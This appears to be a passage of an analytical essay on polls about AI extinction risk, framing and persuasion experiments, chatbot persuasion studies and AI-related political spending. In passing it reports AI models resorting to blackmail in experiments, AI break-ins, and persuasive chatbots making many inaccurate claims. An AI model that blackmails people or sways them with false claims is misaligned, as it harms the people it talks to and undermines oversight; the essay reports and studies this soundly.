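| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Future effects on society | 46 | 31 | 25 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Present impact on society | 39 | 11 | 50 |
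| Gallup, 2026 | More harm or more good | 39 | 9 | 52 |

Rounding makes the YouGov row add up to slightly more than 100. The polls also differ in their questions and in how they recruited people, so the middle option may not explain all the differences in their results. But a forced choice seems to make the public look both more hostile to AI and more favourable to it. A campaigner against AI can truthfully quote the 57% and an AI company the 42%, but both would be leaving out how many people have mixed feelings. Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five polls, so that finding does not depend on whether a poll offers a middle option.

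The same thing happens with proposals to slow AI down. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing development and continuing it, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing may want something in between.

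### Whether September changed people's minds

Reuters reported that the 39% who saw a negative impact was up from 36% in August and was the highest since it began asking in March. Chance alone could produce a rise of that size, because each poll questions a different sample of people. The standard error of the difference between two polls is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, this comes to 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 3.8 points, which is more than the 3-point rise. If opinion had not changed at all, a gap at least this big, up or down, would still appear in roughly one pair of polls in eight or nine.

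A rise is still more likely than a fall. The figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 1 point to an increase of about 7. To distinguish a 3-point change from chance, Reuters would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll, or slightly more to allow for weighting.

Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI give only a snapshot, so few show how opinion changes. In Gallup's series, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. The increase from 2025 to 2026 was greatest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. McClain and Park (2026) of the Pew Research Center report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. But Gallup published its figures before Coxon resigned, and Pew last asked its question in June.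 These series show that opinion was already souring, but they cannot show how the events of September affected it.

Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the resignation. In March 2026, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. That rise is far too large to be chance. The figure was 53% in the poll Quinnipiac released on 30 September, so on this measure the large change came before the resignation. People may still have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life.

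Joining up different pollsters' results can easily create a false trend. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 59% in a Fox News poll in January (RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), 71% in YouGov (2026) in May, and 64% in the Associated Press poll in October. Fox questioned only registered voters, and the three organisations recruit people in different ways, so these figures are weak evidence of a change in opinion, or that Coxon's warning calmed people down.

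YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 "how concerned, if at all," they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 36% at the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs) and 43% again in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Concern fell for a while after the first wave of warnings, although AI kept improving.

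By September 2026, liberals were more worried about AI than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Other polls also show that the gap between the two sides has reversed. In May 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's voters and 60% of Joe Biden's thought AI posed risks to civilisation, Business Insider reported. In a later Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, against 60% of Trump voters. The questions differ too much to compare levels of concern across polls, but within each poll both sides answered the same question, so the direction of the gap can be compared.

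Cues from political figures could explain this, since Trump has called the warnings a "hoax" while Bernie Sanders has campaigned on them. But Steve Bannon has also warned about AI, and some people may have changed how they describe their politics in those three years. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry is also growing in Britain, where a dispute between Trump and the Democrats is a less likely cause.

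### Why a widespread worry can come last

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. The headline's claim that they "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who ranked AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, would have counted as not caring.

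People can say they are very concerned about any number of dangers, but ranking the dangers forces them to say which concern them more. Suppose 60 people out of 100 are concerned about extinction, but 50 of those 60 are more concerned about losing their jobs. A pollster who asks about each danger separately will find a majority concerned about extinction. If the pollster lets each person name only one danger, at most 10 will name extinction, even though everyone has answered consistently.

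Competition between answers can also distort comparisons between groups. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and AI 16%. Republicans picked AI more often than Democrats, by 18% to 12%. But 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so they had fewer left for AI. The result is poor evidence that Republicans were more worried about AI. (Zombies got 3%, a reminder that a few people in any online poll are joking or not paying attention.)

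Extinction can come last even when people rate dangers one by one. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, 54% that inequality would grow, and 33% that AI would cause extinction. The question was about how high each risk was, and it is reasonable to think that AI is more likely to take jobs than to kill everyone. Concern also depends on how terrible the danger would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could call the risk low and still be very concerned, which may be one reason Quinnipiac's figure is so much higher.

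Jain argues that AI's dangers remain theoretical to voters until they see the effects in their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *Terminator*. He mentioned both dangers, but a poll that allowed one answer would have recorded only his concern about jobs.

Polls that make people choose between options can find less support for AI development, just as they find less fear of extinction. Reuters asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and only 23% chose staying ahead. When the Associated Press asked about each goal separately, nearly half said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China.

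### Tests of wording and order

In April 2023, critics told YouGov that its extinction question had followed one that quoted "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed people to worry. YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people, in which it moved the quotation later, also asked about eight other causes of extinction, and let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%, so the question order probably did not produce the original result.

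That 46% put AI fifth among the nine possible causes of human extinction in the second poll. Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. An alien invasion came last, with 25% at least somewhat concerned that one would end the human race. One person in ten was concerned about all nine causes, so some of the concern about AI comes from people who will say they are concerned about almost any catastrophe a pollster mentions.

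Naming a cause also seems to increase concern. Before the poll mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about humanity ending for any reason. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although anyone with that concern should logically have the general one too. A specific cause is easier to imagine, and a poll about AI always names one.

A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* raises a different objection, that the "how concerned" wording probably biases the answers. YouGov's second poll cannot settle this because it used almost the same wording.

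YouGov tested whether wording changed the answers to its question about a six-month pause. It randomly gave each person one of three versions: a bare question, one that mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and one that added their critics' arguments. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points, and the test could have missed an effect of 5 points. YouGov's first poll had found 69% support using the same wording that now got 61%, so the timing or the surrounding questions may have mattered more than the arguments.

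Another possible bias is a tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The 61% in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) was the share who agreed with a statement, and it was well above the 46% YouGov had found a month earlier. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that majorities agreed with both alarming and hopeful statements. About 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that nobody should cross, and 66% that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. Similarly, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones.

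These answers are consistent with agreement bias but do not prove it, since AI could easily have both kinds of outcome. A better test would randomly give half the respondents the statement "AI threatens civilisation" and the other half "AI does not threaten civilisation". If most people in each group agreed with their statement, that would be strong evidence of agreement bias.

### Who writes the question

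Some organisations that pay for polls want a particular answer. AIPI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, polled Americans about government testing of advanced models. It first told respondents that the tests would check whether models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". Those are real purposes of such tests, and respondents who know nothing about the policy need some explanation. But the results show what people think just after reading a list of dangers. An AI company could get a very different result by first telling respondents that testing might delay new medicines, and that result would call for the same caution.

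Sponsorship does not make a result false, and neutral organisations also write loaded questions. News organisations have their own reasons to prefer startling results. Few people will say they oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly", the wording of one option in the Reuters question. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China.

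Readers can best guard against being misled by a poll's wording or order by reading the full questionnaire, including the earlier questions, but this is not always possible. In its August 2025 results, YouGov noted that the survey contained 66 other questions that it did not publish. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* states in its notes that wording and order can influence results. The stated margin of error does not cover these effects.

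### The public and the experts

*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that compared American voters with AI experts. Both groups wanted regulation, but voters thought AI's risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than the experts did.

The gap between researchers and the public is harder to measure on extinction alone. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave percentages, while the public mostly chooses among words. The researchers' question also covered outcomes short of extinction, which Politico's did not mention. If the researchers had answered Politico's question, whether most of them would have been in the 63% depends on whether they would call 5%, their median answer, a moderate risk. The 17% of Americans who think destruction is almost certain are easier to compare with the researchers,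 only about one in twenty of whom gave a figure above 70%.

The two groups look more alike in what they worry about most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the experts' most common choice in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and hacking was the danger that most Americans rated as high in October. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The Hugging Face break-in may have helped bring the public closer to the experts, because it had been in the news all summer.

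In polls, people more familiar with AI have been more likely to worry that it will end humanity, so unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the fear. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. But the difference between users and non-users may be due to age rather than use. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned, and younger people also tend to use AI more. To separate the two explanations, pollsters would have to compare users and non-users of the same age.

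The public is also divided about the leaders of AI companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Two weeks later, 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people must think the warnings are sincere and still distrust the leaders who give them, which is reasonable, since an executive can be afraid of AI and still make promises he won't keep.

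## What experiments show about framing and persuasion

Polls could not show whether Coxon's warning changed anyone's mind, because nobody can ask the same people the same questions in a world where he said nothing. Experimenters approximate that comparison by randomly assigning participants to read different messages, then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads worried people, young people and science fiction fans roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups' average answers differ, the cause is either the message or luck.

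When the number of participants quadruples, the typical chance difference between two groups halves. Researchers usually report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they found if the message had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But someone who tests 20 messages that have no effect will still get one significant result on average. Careful researchers therefore publish their hypotheses before they collect data, which is called preregistration, and adjust their p-values upwards when they run many tests.

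### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

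In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, each group on one subject: existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so the style was nearly the same across the three groups.

In Study 1, participants then rated statements about whether AI would or could cause each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this wording mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, and in Study 3 they asked for all three ratings.

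The headlines about existential risk raised concern about that risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question in Study 3, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

If those headlines also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

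| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

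Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the increase in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. Frightening headlines may make AI look more dangerous in general.

The fall of 0.42 is some evidence against the claim in the paper's title, and its adjusted p-value only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The effect is plausible, since losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. In Study 2, the same headlines seemed, if anything, to make immediate harms look more likely, so people may have thought these harms more likely but less severe.

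The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, which is very hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Either of two differences between the studies could have mattered. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas everyone in Study 3 was American and rated all the statements. The fall in Study 2 could also have been a fluke, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that study and the most striking of many results is the most likely to arise by chance. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale, which is small and within the margin of error.

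Hoes and Gilardi report in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair conclusion and more cautious than the title. People also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Rating scales may be a poor test of the hypothesis, though, because people can rate every danger highly even though their attention is limited. Someone who has read five articles about extinction may not bother with a sixth about biased hiring software. Researchers could measure this trade-off by letting participants choose what to read next, or by giving them money to divide between charities that work on different risks.

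### Distraction of governments and funders

Many critics worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument they make in the press. They say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI and lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation. In their view, it also lets companies steer public debate towards the future and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet, so misinformation, breaches of privacy and biased algorithms get less attention.

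Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims weak. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase, and it could also explain why people began to talk more about extinction. Extra investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. Executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so did academics and others without the same commercial interests. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though readers can check these arguments without trusting him.

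Critics lack evidence for distraction, but it could still be happening. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle the matter, because they tested how ordinary participants rated risks, not how legislators, regulators or donors divided their time and money. The results do make one route less likely, in which voters lose interest in immediate harms and politicians follow them.

Warnings about extinction could still divert institutions' time and money from AI's present harms. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, so hearings on superintelligence leave less time for fraud. Grants are harder to judge, because a donor who funds research on extinction might otherwise have given the money to malaria prevention, not to work on biased algorithms. Committee agendas, agency budgets and grant records from before and after the spring of 2023 would be better evidence than survey answers.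 Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which changed many institutions' priorities at about the same time.

### Human-like language and frightening articles

People routinely describe AI systems as thinking, wanting or deciding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons to worry about this habit. An active verb such as "says" can make a program look like a speaker with intentions, and people may then expect it to behave like a person in other ways. Users attributed understanding and empathy even to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. Human-like words might therefore make a scheming machine seem more plausible, or make a chatbot seem more trustworthy than it is.

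Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans with no computer science background seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that sites such as Netflix use. Some participants read a version that used human terms, and others read a version without them. For example, the first group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the analysis covers the 815 who passed a reading test.

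Human-like language made very little difference. Readers of either version of the articles about language models rated AI's effect on society 0.13 points more favourably afterwards, on a five-point scale. For the articles about recommendation systems, the increases were 0.10 with human-like language and 0.05 without it.

A high p-value cannot show that an effect is absent, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. For societal impact, with both technologies combined, the results were about eight times more probable if the wording had no effect. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, they were about 4 to 9 times more probable if the wording had no effect, and the other result was inconclusive. This evidence is moderate and covers only the effect of reading a few pages. The participants had probably heard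 for years that AI thinks and decides, and such a short text without those words could hardly undo that.

Another group of 97 people read much more alarming material, which Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, they rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower and the effectiveness of safety testing 0.32 points lower, both on five-point scales.

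Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. That leaves some doubt, particularly about safety testing, because the questions on that subject changed between surveys. But participants received their packets at random, so the other four groups can serve as a rough control. Ratings in those groups rose by about 0.10 points for societal impact and 0.18 for safety testing. Compared with those groups, the alarming articles lowered both ratings by about half a point, or an eighth of the scale.

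Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 points among people who had just read warnings about it, and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. It fell in every group because the later questions were more extreme than the earlier ones (one suggested that people might be unable to turn advanced AI systems off). Since it fell least among those who read the warnings, the warnings probably did increase concern about losing control. The comparison is imperfect because the reading test eliminated 19% of one of the other groups but only 3% of the people who read the warnings.

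Hou and colleagues also tested whether Doomsday readers described a chatbot in more human terms after reading. They report strong evidence that readers did, but their Bayes factor of about 2.7 is inconclusive by their own standard.

This experiment can't show which part of the packet changed people's opinions. The packet combined an elite cue (Hinton's reputation), evidence (the blackmail experiments) and language that was often dramatic, so the change could have been learning, distortion or some of each.

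Framing can also change how people weigh risks against benefits. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) randomly assigned 1,150 people in Germany to read a short mock newspaper article that presented robots working beside people in factories as either good or bad for workers' safety, jobs or autonomy. Among readers of the positive articles, benefits made the same difference to the overall verdict however much risk a person saw. Among readers of the negative ones, benefits made less difference the more risk a person saw. An alarming article about AI might similarly lead people to discount its medical uses, although factory robots are much more familiar than superintelligence. Everyone in the study read either a positive or a negative article, so it cannot show whether the negative articles lowered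 opinions of the robots or the positive ones raised them.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

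*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event they could match. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one step on the seven ranges people chose from. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times.

Those who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

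| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had read a great deal about AI risk had presumably heard most of Soares's arguments already, so they had less reason to change their views. The fall among self-described experts is based on two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, which could exaggerate the pattern, because people who have just learned a lot may remember having known less beforehand than they did.

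The event had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an evening about something else, or just because they answered twice. If more people had wanted to come than the hall could hold, the organisers could have assigned seats by lottery and surveyed the people who missed out at the same time as the audience. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the matched results include only about half of the roughly 180 attendees. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker, Soares, also wrote the paper with the moderator, and he had an interest in showing that his arguments persuade people.

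The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who had known only a little beforehand. An hour with one advocate, even with a moderator raising objections, is a weak reason to become more certain about a question on which experts disagree so widely.

### Changing a belief and getting someone to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends almost the opposite of the Harvard result, which might encourage campaigners to talk to newcomers about extinction. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.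 In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three are plausible, but the message test did not distinguish between them. It would have produced the same ranking if people had simply thought extinction unlikely.

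The method also measures only relative appeal, so the messages in the lowest-ranked theme might still have been more persuasive than no message at all. Each theme had only three messages, and one odd message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the average for all of mental health. The test took place before the summer of 2026, when AI systems' break-ins gave people a concrete example of losing control of AI.

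The two studies measured different things, so their results don't really conflict. Soares's listeners said how probable they thought a catastrophe was, while the people in the message test said what would make them act. Someone can leave a lecture convinced that extinction is likely and do nothing because they see nothing useful to do, or sign a petition about children and chatbots without having changed any belief.

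The message test also did not require anyone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a chatbot, which in most cases tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A control group chatted about something non-political. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

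The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, chatbots that focused on facts about the issue were among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst of eight at getting people to sign it, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Chatbots that could combine all the techniques, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act, raised it by 23.7 points. Overall, the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did.

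Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, with r = 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation and r = 0.18 across the eight strategies. Both figures rest on very few data points. Even with 15, the margin of error is about 0.5 in either direction, so a moderate link remains possible, but researchers cannot assume that a message that changes minds will also change behaviour. If the same holds for AI risk, a lecture that raises newcomers' estimates by 12 points may produce fewer letters to politicians than a reminder sent to people who are already worried.

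Trippenbach and colleagues want to use this gap. They accept that AI may cause extinction and hope public concern about jobs and children will create demand for policies that also reduce that risk. This is nearly the distraction hypothesis in reverse, with immediate harms attracting support for work on existential risk. Every message in such a campaign could be true. But a parent who signs up because they are worried about children using chatbots might not know that the organisers also want to prevent extinction, and might have asked different questions if they had.

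### Chatbots as persuaders

Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 tested how well chatbots change political opinions. The larger, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), collected 76,977 responses from British adults who talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The study later appeared in *Science*. The average persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

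In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the size of this advantage may depend on the model and the experimental design. Both studies give some reason to worry less about propaganda tailored to each voter's weaknesses. Messages adapted to the individual did not clearly beat generic ones in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, and information about the user added only about 0.4 points in Hackenburg and colleagues'.

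Chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, 19% of which were inaccurate across all the conversations. Telling GPT-4o to focus on information made it more persuasive but raised the share of inaccurate claims from 22% to 38%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

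The falsehoods may not be what persuaded people. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says that AIs are equally persuasive when telling the truth or lying. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of what a thoroughly dishonest chatbot could achieve. Their comparison across all conditions is better evidence. False claims gave no extra advantage once they adjusted for the total number of claims. A chatbot that produces many claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

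Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran the other set of experiments, published in Nature, during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to the journal's press release, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. The chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with it and had a larger effect on opponents. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although Lin and colleagues had told them to stick to facts. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

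By 2026 chatbots were better than skilled people at persuasion in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Speed and length explain much of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children.

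These experiments concern political issues, candidates and charities, so the figures may not carry over to opinions about AI. There is reason to expect a large effect, because many people know little about AI, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat greater among people who knew less about an issue. But people may distrust an AI that tells them AI is safe. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. Users who remember that an AI company made the chatbot might discount its reassurances in the same way.

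Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and the companies that make them have a commercial interest in what the public believes about AI. The experiments show that such a company could use its chatbot to influence opinion, but they don't show that any company does. Campaigners who wanted to frighten people about AI could do the same without an AI lab's budget. With extra training, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the much larger commercial models.

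### Decay, repetition and rival messages

Almost all these researchers measured opinions within minutes of delivering the message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* followed up with some participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. A single follow-up cannot show how long the remaining effect lasts. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, 40% becomes 16% after two months and less than 1% after six. But if people forget most of a conversation quickly and keep the rest, the 40% could last for years.

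Decay makes single-session experiments overstate the lasting effect of one message, but they may understate the effect of a message that people hear again and again. Suppose a message moves opinion by *E* points, and a fraction *r* of that survives until the person next hears it. If the effects simply add up, the total after many hearings approaches

E(1 + r + r² + …) = E/(1 − r).

If people hear the message monthly and *r* = 0.4, the total is about 1.7 times *E*. The effect of a 10-point message would eventually reach nearly 17 points just after each hearing and fall to about 7 before the next. If people hear it weekly and the effect decays at the same steady rate, *r* is about 0.8 and the total is roughly five times *E*. An effect too small to detect in one session, such as that of human-like language, could therefore matter if people encountered such language every day.

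Real people are unlikely to follow the formula exactly. They get bored, and each repetition probably adds less than the one before. But repetition could add more if it set off an availability cascade.

Most experiments also present only one side. In the election experiments, each American participant talked with a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. Outside an experiment, someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may hear the same day that the warning is a hoax. The two messages might cancel out, or people might believe the one they heard first or the one from a speaker they already trusted. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to receive a warning, a reassurance, both in varying order, or neither, and ask them about AI again after six months.

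Even then, the participants would be people who had agreed to take part, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it may be hard to get anyone to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

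## Paid campaigns on both sides

AI companies, their investors and their critics all pay to influence what Americans think about AI and whom they elect to regulate it. Anyone with enough money can decide who sees which message, as researchers did in the experiments.

Public records show part of this spending. American political committees must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Google and Meta publish data on political advertisements, including who placed them, roughly how much they cost and roughly how many views they got. These sources reveal little about paid influencers, who often don't disclose who paid them, so investigators look for other evidence, such as the links influencers share. All this evidence can show attempts to persuade the public, but it doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's views.

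### How donors stay anonymous

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It opposes regulations that it thinks would constrain AI innovation. Super PACs must name their donors, so *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, could trace the $125 million that Leading the Future's network had received. The money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; and the firm's founders, including Marc Andreessen.

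Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in Federal Election Commission data that Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. The payment appeared there only because Leading the Future has to report its spending. Even a much larger donation made directly by an AI company would not have appeared in any election filing.

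Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety regulation, has the opposite structure, with the nonprofit at the top funding three super PACs. It gave them $24.3 million in total, according to Koltai's figures. The super PACs' filings list Public First Action as a donor, but not the people or companies that fund it. The nonprofit's best-known backer is Anthropic, which has given it $40 million.

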